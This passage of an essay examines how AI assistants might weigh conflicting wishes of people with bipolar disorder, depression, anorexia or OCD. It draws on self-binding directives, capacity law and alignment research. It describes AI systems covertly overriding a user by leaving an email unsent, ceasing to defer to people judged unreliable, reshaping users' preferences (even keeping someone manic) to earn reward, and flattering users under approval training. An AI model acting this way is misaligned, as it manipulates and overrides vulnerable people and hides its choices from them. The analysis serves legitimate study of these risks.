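| Well self | Don't pay | Don't send it | Depends whether "well" means before or after the illness |
| Longest-lasting pattern | Don't pay | Don't send it, unless she has been depressed for most of her career | Steer her back to law |
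| Later endorsement | Probably don't pay | No clear answer | Support the new life |

An AI that follows the present self needs no diagnosis, and it treats the lawyer properly. But it also lets a man spend savings that took twenty years to build while he is in a mood that may last three weeks. The well-self rule protects the savings, but it requires somebody to decide when he is well, and that person could call any unwelcome wish a symptom.

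Favoring the values a person has held longest has the same weaknesses as testing whether a value fits the rest of the person's life. If the teacher has been depressed for six of the past ten years, this method would favor her low opinion of her teaching. It would also give the lawyer's new outlook less weight than her years in law.

Later endorsement also fails, though less obviously. Once the teacher recovers, she may be glad of her choice whether she resigned and found other work or stayed. Her approval would then support whichever course the assistant had taken. The man might also approve of the nightclub if it happened to make money, but that would not show he was in a fit state to buy it.

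None of the four rules handles all three cases. A fifth option is to let the person choose the rule, as some people with bipolar disorder already do.

### Binding oneself in advance

A self-binding directive is an instruction that someone gives while well about how others should treat them during a later episode of illness, even if they object at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People can usually withdraw an ordinary advance statement, but according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, they cannot revoke a self-binding directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

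The main purpose of a self-binding directive is to get treatment sooner. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) explain that people showing early warning signs usually do not yet meet the legal criteria for compulsory admission. By the time they do, they may have lost money or damaged a marriage. In a directive, the person describes their own warning signs, says what treatment they want, and often names a relative or friend who can recognise the signs and raise the alarm.

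Few legal systems provide for this. Of the three that Scholten and colleagues compared in 2023, only the Netherlands had explicit rules. People there aged 16 or over can write a directive with their clinician if an independent doctor confirms that they have decision-making capacity, the ability to make the decision in question. They must specify in the directive when compulsory treatment should start, how long it may last and when it must stop. German law makes advance directives binding, but does not let people set conditions for compulsory treatment. England and Wales had no specific provision. A person could ask in advance for an assessment under the Mental Health Act, but two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that admission was necessary.

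Dutch law has recognised self-binding directives since 2008, yet few people have one. Getting legal authorisation to act on a directive can take more than four weeks, which defeats much of its purpose. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One of the seven said she never becomes dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission, so without the directive nobody could admit her against her will. The policy expert said that for some people, having a directive brought enough peace of mind to continue treatment as outpatients. The researchers found the seven through the professionals they interviewed, so people who regretted signing may have been harder to reach.

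### What people with bipolar disorder think of the idea

The largest body of evidence on support for self-binding comes from a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that, of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it.

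They also analysed 565 written explanations. Of the 463 people who explained their support, 89 per cent said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as avoiding harm. Several described themselves when ill as a different person, or said that only the views they held when well were their true wishes. One person who already had such an arrangement, which permitted staff to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

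The 65 people who explained their opposition agreed less on their reasons. About half had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Forty per cent argued that what they think during an episode is still valid, and the same proportion saw a threat to their rights or autonomy. One respondent described being happy and productive while manic, considered depression far more destructive, and expected a psychiatrist to insist on treating both. A well-self rule would misjudge this person's values, because even when well they value some of what mania brings.

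Being detained does not seem to have turned people against self-binding. Among those who explained their views, 36 per cent of supporters had been detained under the Mental Health Act, compared with 25 per cent of opponents. But the 77 per cent figure probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Fewer than 6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and most of those who explained their answers were white, female and well educated. The question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It was about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agrees with, and did not mention force.

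### Can an earlier self bind a later one?

Critics object that the person who signed the directive has no authority over the person who now refuses treatment. In one version of this objection, people's values, beliefs and plans make them who they are, and severe mania changes many of these at once. By that standard, the signer and the refuser are different people, and the refuser never agreed to the directive.

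This version has implications that are hard to accept. If the manic man is a different person from the well one, he has no right to spend the well man's savings, and the man who recovers should not have to honour the nightclub lease. Rejecting directives would also let the manic self bind the well one through leases, debts and resignations, without letting the well self bind the manic one.

Another version of the objection, which makes no claim about identity, is that people are entitled to change their minds and can release themselves from promises they make to themselves. The usual reply is that a directive should take effect only once the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, so it never overrides a competent change of mind. Most respondents in the survey by Gergel and colleagues seemed to take this condition for granted, and they described the shift into illness as clear.

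The reply works well for severe episodes but less well for the early stage, when a directive is most useful, because the person may still have capacity then and clinicians find it hard to tell. Some proposed directives would apply whether or not the person had lost capacity, and the objection applies fully to those. The earlier self therefore has authority only over choices the person cannot currently make. The nightclub buyer can decide in advance what should happen if he loses capacity in March, but the lawyer has been well for three years, so her younger self has no similar claim over her.

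### Looking back

When people are later glad of treatment they resisted, that seems to vindicate those who overruled them. Tan and colleagues interviewed 29 young women, aged 15 to 26, with current or recent anorexia. All thought compulsory treatment was right when it was needed to save a life, and many were grateful for treatment they had fought at the time. One said that she would have kept losing weight until she died, and that she hated to think others might have let that happen because she said no.

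The women agreed much less about compulsion when life was not at risk. Most thought recovery required some cooperation from the patient. Some still resented how others had treated them, more often because they had felt dismissed or belittled than because of the restrictions. One said that having to gain weight so quickly had made her vomit after meals.

Only two of the 29 women had ever been under a legal treatment order, but 15 described losing their freedom to choose, for example because doctors threatened an order or parents consented for them. The researchers recruited everyone through treatment centres, so the sample excluded women who had died and probably missed those who had cut all contact with services.

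Even in a perfect sample, patients' gratitude may be weak evidence that compulsion served their values, because treatment for anorexia involves persuasion and may change the values by which they later judge it. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients would be grateful for compulsion that served their values, and that 60 per cent would be grateful even for compulsion that did not. An observer who thought it equally likely that compulsion had or had not served a patient's values should, after hearing the patient express gratitude, raise the probability that it had only from 50 to 57 per cent.

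With deep brain stimulation, doctors can sometimes check for this by asking the patient the same questions with the current on and off. Pugh and colleagues recommend this comparison, and would give less weight to a wish to continue stimulation if it conflicts with what the patient says when the current is off. Therapy can't be switched off in this way, but a self-binding directive offers a partial substitute because it records what the person thought before the treatment began. If they asked for treatment in advance and were grateful afterwards, persuasion during that treatment cannot explain the request, although earlier treatment might.

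### When a system is rewarded for changing someone

When psychiatrists change a patient's values, they usually do so to treat an illness, but an AI system might change a person's values to make that person easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this risk with a model in which a person can be in different "cognitive states", made up of preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The designer has to choose which state's reward function to use to evaluate each action.

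In one of their examples, Diana is tired and on the sofa. At each step her AI trainer can prompt her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or returns her to that state. While tired, she gives doing nothing a score of 10 and a prompt −100. While energetic, she gives doing nothing −100 and a prompt 100. Over three steps, starting tired, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Never prompt | Always prompt |
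|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana's throughout | 30 | −300 |
| Energetic Diana's throughout | −300 | 300 |
| Those of her state at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Those of her state at the end | 30 | 300 |

The third row resembles the present-self rule, and it favours changing her. Over two steps, never prompting would score 20 and always prompting 0, but from the third step onwards always prompting scores higher. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective. The last row resembles later endorsement and favours changing her even if there is only one step. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closest to this rule, because people judge an answer after reading it.

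Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to Diana and to Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea beforehand and wants more of the material afterwards. Many people would accept the prompts to Diana but object to what happens to Bob, and a rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases. The scores would also fit a man with bipolar disorder who dreads late-night business ideas while well and craves them while manic. A system that maximised his scores over time would have an incentive to keep him manic.

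Asking a person in each state how strongly they feel does not help. Bob could score the first exposure at −1,000 to protect himself, but the conspiracy theorist he might become could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

Designers could instead fix the reward function at the start. This works if the system happens to learn the function at a good time. If it learned the teacher's values in her second month of depression, it might keep helping her leave teaching after she had recovered. If it learned the man's values while he was manic, it could have a reason to push him back into mania whenever he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

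They also consider more cautious objectives. One permits an action only if the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, whatever state they were in. In the examples of Diana and Bob, the system would therefore do nothing. Another requires the person's reward function to change just as it would have without the system. For someone with bipolar disorder, those changes would include relapses, so a reminder to take lithium could break the rule by preventing one.

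Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives they compare either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be very useful. They also acknowledge that their model has no direct way for a person to say how they would like to change. A self-binding directive expresses that kind of preference.

### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose making such preferences part of the system's objective. Their system would try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it changes the person. It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline, make their factual beliefs less accurate, or increase conflict between their short-term wants and their longer-term values. At the end, the person should endorse the whole course of events. When the system is unsure what they value, it should favour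 actions that keep their options open.

The last of these limits is the most useful for the teacher. An assistant could offer to draft a request for sick leave as well as the resignation letter. Sick leave would let her wait until the depression lifts to decide whether to return or resign. But if she has good reasons to leave, each month of delay keeps her in a job she doesn't want.

Requiring the person's endorsement at the end has the same weakness as relying on gratitude after treatment, since the system may have shaped the person who endorses. The result can also depend on when the period ends. If it ends in a manic week, the person will be manic when deciding whether to endorse. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of each limit and the choice of baseline, and they accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Their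 framework has not yet produced a working system. Its main advance over simply satisfying preferences is that a system could fail by changing someone in the wrong way, even if that person ended up pleased.

### What an assistant could record

A value learner that keeps one running estimate of what a person wants will average their manic, depressed and well wishes into something they may never have wanted. It would do better to keep the statements separate and store four things:

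- what the person said, in their own words, with the date;
- the state they seemed to be in, including how they described it themselves, any change in sleep or medication, and how uncertain the label is;
- what the assistant had recently shown or suggested to them, in case it influenced the statement;
- any rule the person has made for resolving conflicts between their states.

An AI that labels a person's mood should also record how uncertain the label is, because the signs are ambiguous. Someone who sleeps three hours a night for a week may be manic or may have a new baby. If the system stored only the word "manic", it could not correct a wrong label later.

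A useful rule is narrow. For example, the nightclub buyer might write, while he is well, that if he sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights running and then asks to spend more than £500, the assistant should wait three days and ring his sister. This rule specifies the warning signs, the decisions it covers and who can check. It does not cover his friendships or his politics, so the assistant should not use it to discount what he says about those. He should also set a date to review the rule, since many respondents to the Bipolar UK survey worried about plans going out of date.

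The assistant should keep a record of his objections, even when his rule forbids acting on them. If he complains in every episode that the three-day wait is too long, and still partly agrees when he is well, he may want to shorten it. Dismissing the complaints as symptoms and deleting them would hide the best evidence that the rule needs changing.

People usually write such rules after they have been through earlier episodes. The choir singer has never been depressed before, so she has had no reason to tell her assistant how to handle a request like this one. Once she is well, the assistant could ask what she would want it to do if she made a similar request in another episode.

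## Paternalism: when a system may depart from what a person asks

The choir singer left no instruction for a time like this, so her assistant has to decide whether to send the cancellation email she requested. If it held the email back because it believed she would be happier in the choir, that would be paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding someone's choice for their own good. Few people object to every case of paternalism. How acceptable it is depends largely on whether anything was wrong with the choice and on who is interfering.

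### Kinds of paternalism

Tarasenko-Struc, in *The Thin End of the Wedge?*, uses "soft paternalism" to mean interfering with people who lack a relevant fact or are under some controlling influence, or interfering to find out whether they are. An example is knocking a glass of petrol out of a friend's hand when the friend thinks it is gin. Hard paternalism restricts a choice that is already voluntary and informed, as when a husband hides his wife's cigarettes even though she knows the risks and has decided to keep smoking.

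Paternalism can also be divided into weak paternalism, which stops people from choosing means that would defeat their own goals, and strong paternalism, which stops them from pursuing goals that someone else thinks are mistaken or harmful. Suppose the singer wants to leave so that the other altos sound better, but they would struggle without her. If the assistant holds back her email for that reason, that is weak paternalism. If she wants quiet evenings and the assistant holds back the email because it thinks singing would be better for her, that is strong paternalism.

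A value learner can easily mistake strong paternalism for weak, because it works from its own estimate of the person's goals. If that estimate is wrong, the system will replace her goals while recording that it is helping her reach them.

### Where medicine and law draw the line

Doctors usually assess a patient's decision-making capacity to decide whether the patient may refuse treatment. Under the dominant test, by Grisso and Appelbaum, the patient must be able to express a choice, understand the medical facts, appreciate that those facts apply to them, and reason about what each option would mean for the things they value. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a person may be able to decide about a choir but not about surgery.

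Tarasenko-Struc gives the example of K, a 20-year-old woman with anorexia who weighs 85 pounds. Several gastroenterologists have found nothing wrong with her stomach, but she insists that her digestion is the problem and refuses a feeding tube because she thinks it would make things worse. She can state her choice, follow what the doctors tell her and reason about it, but she lacks appreciation because she can't believe that the diagnosis applies to her.

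In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that a person has capacity. Anyone who says otherwise must show, on the balance of probabilities, that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Others must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide. If the person still can't, someone else decides in their best interests, after considering their past and present wishes, beliefs and values.

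The Act also provides that an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. Without this rule, the test could become circular, with a refusal that looks irrational counting as proof that the patient could not decide. Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, found this kind of reasoning in interviews with eight psychiatrists in Stockholm. The psychiatrists mostly named the standard abilities, but they also tended to regard psychiatric patients who refused treatment as incapable. When patients with physical illnesses ignored medical advice, the same doctors thought them unwise but able to decide. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show how a test of ability can turn into a test of agreement with the doctor. A system trained on such assessments would learn the same mistake.

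Psychiatric law often applies whether or not a person has the capacity to decide. In Sweden, doctors may forcibly treat someone who has a serious psychiatric disorder and an imperative need for care if that person either refuses care or cannot decide. Because refusal is enough, the law covers patients who are capable of deciding. England's Mental Health Act also allows doctors to detain people who have capacity.

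### The dispute over "will and preferences"

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must provide the support people need to use it, along with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states may not use a test of mental ability to remove a person's right to decide. It told states to replace substitute decision-making with support. It also said that if significant efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences rather than their best interests.

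On the committee's reading, the Mental Capacity Act breaches the convention because it takes decisions away from people who fail its test. The committee's point about equality is strong, because the Act applies only to people with an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A healthy person who reasons just as badly keeps the right to decide. The Stockholm interviews also suggest that doctors may judge psychiatric patients more harshly even when the formal test is the same for everyone.

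A person's will and preferences can conflict, which is a difficulty for the committee. The nightclub buyer, for example, wants to spend savings that took him twenty years to build. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that "will" should mean a person's deep and fairly stable commitments and "preferences" what they want at the moment, with will taking priority when the two conflict. This gives the man's sister some guidance, but somebody has to judge which of his wishes are deep, which is as hard as judging whether a value fits the rest of someone's life.

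In practice, the two approaches often lead to the same result. If the man wrote down while well that he wanted large payments delayed, this would count as evidence about his best interests under the Act, and the committee could treat it as his will. The approaches differ most when he has left no such evidence, has had every kind of support, and still insists on paying. Under the Act, someone could stop the payment if mania had left him unable to weigh the consequences. The committee's reading seems to require letting him make it.

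The committee reserves a "best interpretation" of what someone wants for people whose wishes others cannot establish after serious effort. The choir singer is talking with her assistant, so it should ask her what she wants before it interprets anything, even though a value learner might seem ideal for producing such an interpretation.

### The puzzle of force-feeding

Doctors commonly accept that they may force-feed a dangerously malnourished patient with anorexia if doing so is necessary to save her life and likely to help her recover. They also accept that a patient who has the capacity to decide may refuse life-saving treatment. Some patients with anorexia pass the capacity test, so Tarasenko-Struc asks how both views can be right.

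They are easy to reconcile for some patients, such as K, who lacks capacity. J, a 23-year-old swimmer, experiences his anorexia as an alien force that threatens everything he cares about, and he knows that he needs treatment. Feeding him would be soft or weak paternalism, because it would help him do what he wants. There may be many patients like J. In one interview study that Tarasenko-Struc cites, more than two thirds felt that they had less control over restricting their food.

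E is 34 and has admired thin women since adolescence. She has given up tennis, travel and most of her friends to be thin. When her doctor tells her that she will die within a year without therapy, she replies that she will take the risk because she cannot imagine life without her anorexia. She understands her situation, and neither a false belief nor an unwanted compulsion explains her refusal. If her team did not yet know this, they could feed her until they found out, but feeding her after that would be hard paternalism.

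One response is to widen the definition of incapacity to include E. Adding a test for pathological values runs into the problems already described. Louis Charland and colleagues suggest instead that anorexia is a "passion", an abnormal emotional state in which a person's reasoning serves one fixed idea. But ambition and romantic love can have the same effect. Tarasenko-Struc imagines a man so devoted to football that he would rather die than lose a foot. His doctors would think him foolish but would still need his consent to amputate.

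Jennifer Hawkins proposes a test that a value learner could easily imitate. On her account, a patient who has the four abilities still lacks capacity if there is good evidence that he is making a serious mistake by his own standards, and if he has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Tarasenko-Struc replies with the case of a smoker who has early lung cancer and a good prognosis, but refuses chemotherapy because it failed to save his mother. The refusal is probably a serious mistake, and nicotine dependence makes people more prone to mistakes, but his dependence is unrelated to his reason for refusing. A system that combined an estimated loss with a diagnosis would overrule him. To avoid this, it would also have to require evidence that the condition caused the decision.

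Others accept that E has capacity but still argue for treating her. Simona Giordano points out that death from anorexia is avoidable, that E might live happily for years and be grateful, and that her family would suffer if she died. All of this could also be true of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood or a hunger striker. Jennifer Radden argues that people are so closely connected to those around them that a patient's family should share in the decision. Sharing the decision would also let conservative relatives veto a transfusion that a more liberal Witness had accepted.

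Tarasenko-Struc concludes that nobody has yet justified force-feeding patients like E without also permitting force against many people whom doctors now leave alone. The conclusion depends on a strong principle against overruling capable patients, which the paper assumes without defending. A reader who cannot accept E's death may prefer to weaken the principle. But a developer should be wary of basing general rules on her case, because a rule broad enough to include E would also affect the smoker and the football fan, whose choices are much more common than hers.

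### Why a diagnosis or a fitted number is not enough

People with serious mental illness often still have the capacity to make their own decisions. According to Sjöstrand and colleagues, mania and psychosis affect the abilities involved, but the proportion of patients who lack capacity may be similar on psychiatric wards and in general hospitals. A diagnosis is a reason to check whether a patient has capacity. One psychiatrist interviewed for the study said depression could distort a patient's appreciation of his situation, so that he would say it made no difference whether he lived because nobody had ever wanted him. If the singer tells her assistant that the choir has always wanted her gone, the assistant has reason to ask more questions, but it can't infer her beliefs from her diagnosis alone.

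A fitted parameter is even less closely related to capacity, because none of the four abilities is a learning rate or a reward sensitivity. A woman who learns too much from bad evenings can still understand that the altos have a waiting list, believe that it applies to her, and decide that she doesn't mind. Estimates from one laboratory task also poorly predict how the same person learns elsewhere.

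Clinicians who suspect incapacity can examine the patient, order a blood test, come back the next day, and ask relatives and other doctors what the patient is normally like (a collateral history). An assistant usually cannot do these things. It may have years of the singer's messages, but these are mostly what she chose to write. Calling her sister without permission would breach her confidence.

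There are also safeguards against a clinician's mistakes. In England, a doctor acting alone normally cannot detain someone for treatment, the detention has a time limit, and the patient can appeal to a tribunal. The doctors can lose their licences. An assistant that quietly leaves an email unsent gives no reasons and has no second assessor, and the singer cannot appeal because she believes the choir has her resignation. Developers could add some of these safeguards by making the system announce every departure from an instruction, keep a log and pass complaints to a person, but the system would still have no legal authority to decide for her.

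### From complying to overriding

Between sending the email and blocking it, the assistant has several other options.

| Response | What it would mean for the singer | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Send the cancellation | Her request |
| Ask | Ask whether she would rather pause her membership | A real chance that her answer will change what happens |
| Inform | Tell her that there is a waiting list for altos | A relevant fact she may not know |
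| Suggest a small trial | Propose going to one more rehearsal before deciding | Some chance that she expects too little from it |
| Delay an irreversible step | Hold the email until tomorrow evening, and say so | A serious loss that waiting could prevent |
| Follow an earlier directive | Do what she asked, while well, for requests like this | A directive that covers this decision and these signs |
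| Decline to help | Refuse to send it, and leave her free to do so herself | Serious harm, or a limit on the assistant's role |
| Override | Stop the cancellation from reaching the choir | Incapacity for this decision, legal authority and a route of appeal |

The assistant leaves the decision with her if it asks or informs her honestly and only once. Five reminders about the waiting list would pressure her. Declining differs from overriding because she can still write to the choir herself, but the assistant has to tell her that it has declined. Otherwise the effect is the same as blocking the email.

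How much a trial helps depends on why her expectation is low. If a few unlucky evenings put her off, she may discover by going back that she was wrong. A trial would help less if her expectation has settled at a low level because she always learns more from bad evenings than from good ones. In the learning model, one more rehearsal would then, on average, leave her expectation unchanged. She might get more from writing down how each evening went and reading the notes before she decides.

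### The choir request as a calculation

Let p be the probability that the singer's wish is disordered, meaning here that it comes from her depression and that acting on it would go against what she values. Suppose that wrongly overriding her costs 9 and wrongly complying costs 3, in whatever units measure harm to her, and that the right action costs nothing. The expected costs are:

Comply: 3p

Override: 9(1 − p)

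Overriding is better than complying when 9(1 − p) < 3p, or when p is above 75 per cent. A third option is a short delay, which causes a loss of 0.5 whether or not the wish is disordered and always prevents the loss from complying with a disordered wish. Delaying is better than complying when 0.5 < 3p, or when p is above about 17 per cent. It is also better than overriding unless 9(1 − p) < 0.5, so when a delay is possible, overriding is the best choice only if p is above about 94 per cent.

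| Chance that the wish is disordered | Comply | Delay | Override | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.1 | Comply |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.3 | Delay |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Delay |
| 97% | 2.91 | 0.5 | 0.27 | Override |

The delay looks this good because the calculation assumes that waiting always prevents the loss. Depression often lasts for months, so holding an email overnight won't cure it. If waiting prevented the loss only half the time, delaying would beat complying only if the singer's wish were at least 33 per cent likely to be disordered. A delay is more useful if something will happen during it, such as a conversation with a friend or a reply from the choir secretary about pausing her membership.

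People will disagree about the size of these losses, and some of this disagreement is about facts. If the choir takes lapsed members back at any time, the loss from wrongly complying might be 0.3 instead of 3. A delay with a loss of 0.5 would then never be worthwhile, and overriding would beat complying only above 97 per cent. The assistant could settle this by reading the choir's rules.

The system cannot look up whether 9 is the right penalty for wrongly overriding her. The penalty represents the harm of having a machine decide something about her own life when nothing was wrong with her choice. Hawkins treats autonomy as one part of well-being, and defends limited force in anorexia because it saves a great deal of welfare and takes away little freedom over a lifetime. Someone who reasoned this way about the choir might set the penalty at 1, and overriding would then be better than complying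 above 25 per cent. Tarasenko-Struc thinks doctors should not weigh a capable patient's refusal against the benefits to the patient at all, because the refusal settles the matter. On that view no number is correct, and a developer who enters one has already adopted Hawkins's approach.

The zeros are also questionable. Some of the young women Tan and colleagues interviewed accepted that their treatment had been necessary but still resented how dismissive the staff had been. If overriding a disordered wish causes the singer a loss of 1, through humiliation and lost trust, the threshold rises from 75 to 82 per cent.

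Relying on p also raises a legal problem, because p is the probability that depression is behind the wish, while the legal test is whether she is able to decide. She may be able to decide even if depression is behind the wish. If she is able to decide about her own choir membership, as she very probably is, the assistant has no right to override her even when p is 97 per cent. The assistant also can't check its estimate of p against outcomes, so it can't be expected to tell 10 per cent from 25 per cent, although the best response changes between them. For this request, it should mention the waiting list, ask once whether she would rather pause, and send the email if she says no. If it proposes waiting a day, she should be able to refuse.

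### What should an AI serve?

A developer could design an assistant to act on its best estimate of what is good for the person. This would avoid some mistakes that a more obedient system would carry out. Supporters of this design can also argue that uncertainty would still give the assistant reason to defer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that can act at once or first give a person the chance to stop it. If the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person chooses perfectly, the robot never does worse by letting them decide.

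That result weakens as the person becomes less reliable. Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +1 to someone and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. A robot that goes ahead without asking gains them 0.2 on average. If it lets them decide and they always judge correctly, they gain 0.6. If they judge correctly only half the time, they gain 0.1, and the robot does better by not asking. A system that treated depression as evidence of poor judgement would therefore stop deferring to depressed people, even though doctors and courts recognise that the diagnosis doesn't show that someone is unable to decide.

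The opposite policy is to do whatever the person says. Users can predict what such a system will do, and it doesn't need to diagnose anyone. But if the person told it at four in the morning to pay £40,000 for the nightclub, it would do so without asking any questions.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. They propose that a system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects should help negotiate. A human secretary who received the singer's request might say "Are you sure? There's a waiting list", and would then send the letter without ringing the singer's doctor. A bank clerk could hold the nightclub payment while checking for fraud, because customers know that banks do this.

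Role-based norms have an advantage over the threshold calculation, because nobody has to estimate p to know what an assistant may do. They also give the singer grounds for complaint if the assistant breaks them. But AI assistants have no long tradition to draw on, and one system may act as secretary, bank clerk and confidant in the same evening. Widely accepted norms can also be unjust, as they were in 1965, when doctors commonly treated homosexuality as a disorder. Even so, roles seem the best way to set the outer limits on what a system may do. Within those limits, its estimates of what someone values can help it choose what to ask or mention.

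### What developers tell their models to do

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

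OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they might want on reflection. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. The model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

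This rules out the worst thing the singer's assistant could do, which is to leave her email unsent because it predicts she will want to be in the choir by spring. It lets the assistant ask the question and tell her about the waiting list. It is less helpful when the illness affects reflection itself. A person who is angry at noon can usually think clearly by the evening, but the teacher in her second month of depression may reflect for a week and become more certain that she has never been any good. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, and the same criticism applies to the angry email.

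Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude, and takes precedence over the company's other guidance. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term well-being. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their well-being against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Leaving a choir is much less dangerous, so Claude should help the singer leave if she still wants to after hearing about the waiting list.

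Both companies say that their models do not always behave as these documents intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so the nightclub buyer, while well, could presumably tell GPT to wait three days before any large payment. Holding him to that instruction would be harder. In the Spec's 2025 versions, a user's later instruction replaced an earlier one that it contradicted. That rule is sensible for ordinary changes of mind, but it would let him cancel the wait at four in the morning, just when he had wanted it to apply.

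## User approval as evidence of what distressed people value

Published rules are only one influence on how a chatbot behaves. Developers also train models on approval, which they gather from annotators' comparisons and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A chatbot trained this way is a value learner that uses approval from its millions of users as evidence of what they value. But someone who is anxious, manic or deluded may sincerely approve of a reply that makes their condition worse.

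### How approval enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model is trained with several reward signals. The model writes replies to a prompt, the signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One signal might measure whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts.

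Suppose a frank reply scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one by the developer's standards, but 0.5 lower in user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the developer's standards have weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when 0.5w > 0.3(1 − w), or when w is above 37.5 per cent. Raising w from 35 to 40 per cent would therefore teach the model to flatter rather than be frank, even if nobody's opinion of either reply had changed.

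People usually rate a reply just after reading it, so even an honest rating can reflect their state at the time. At four in the morning, the nightclub buyer would probably prefer a reply that praised his plan to one that suggested waiting until Monday. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might mark down any reply that questioned this, because he would think it was wrong.

### Reassurance that leads to more questions

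People who compulsively seek reassurance can give a good rating to an answer that leaves them worse off. *Position* (Guo, Du et al., 2025) discusses a person who writes that a dog passed very close to them, that they aren't sure whether it touched them, and that they are worried about rabies. For most people, the best answer is that the risk is negligible. But the researchers regard this kind of doubt about being touched as a classic symptom of OCD. Direct reassurance may relieve the doubt briefly but hinder recovery, so clinicians advise patients with OCD not to seek it.

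As an example with invented numbers, suppose a man with OCD asks a chatbot ten such questions in one week and rates every reply. If it reassures him every time, his questions increase by 10 per cent a week, and he gives 90 per cent of the replies a thumbs-up. If it answers each worry once and then reminds him of what he is practising with his therapist, his questions fall by 20 per cent a week, but he gives only 40 per cent of the replies a thumbs-up.

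| | Questions in week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Total over eight weeks | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure every time | 10 | 13 | 19 | 114 | 103 |
| Answer once, then remind | 10 | 5 | 2 | 42 | 17 |

Constant reassurance gets a higher approval rate and more approvals. It also gives him more influence over training as he gets worse, because he submits almost twice as many ratings in week 8 as in week 1.

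His thumbs-up is good evidence that he felt better after reading the reply, but poor evidence that he wants to spend his evenings asking about rabies. If someone else asked once, felt relieved and forgot about the dog, the same click would mean the reply had worked. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need to know what each person did next.

### What users approved of in conversations with Claude

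In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gives the rates of severe disempowerment potential in its own summary.

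| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

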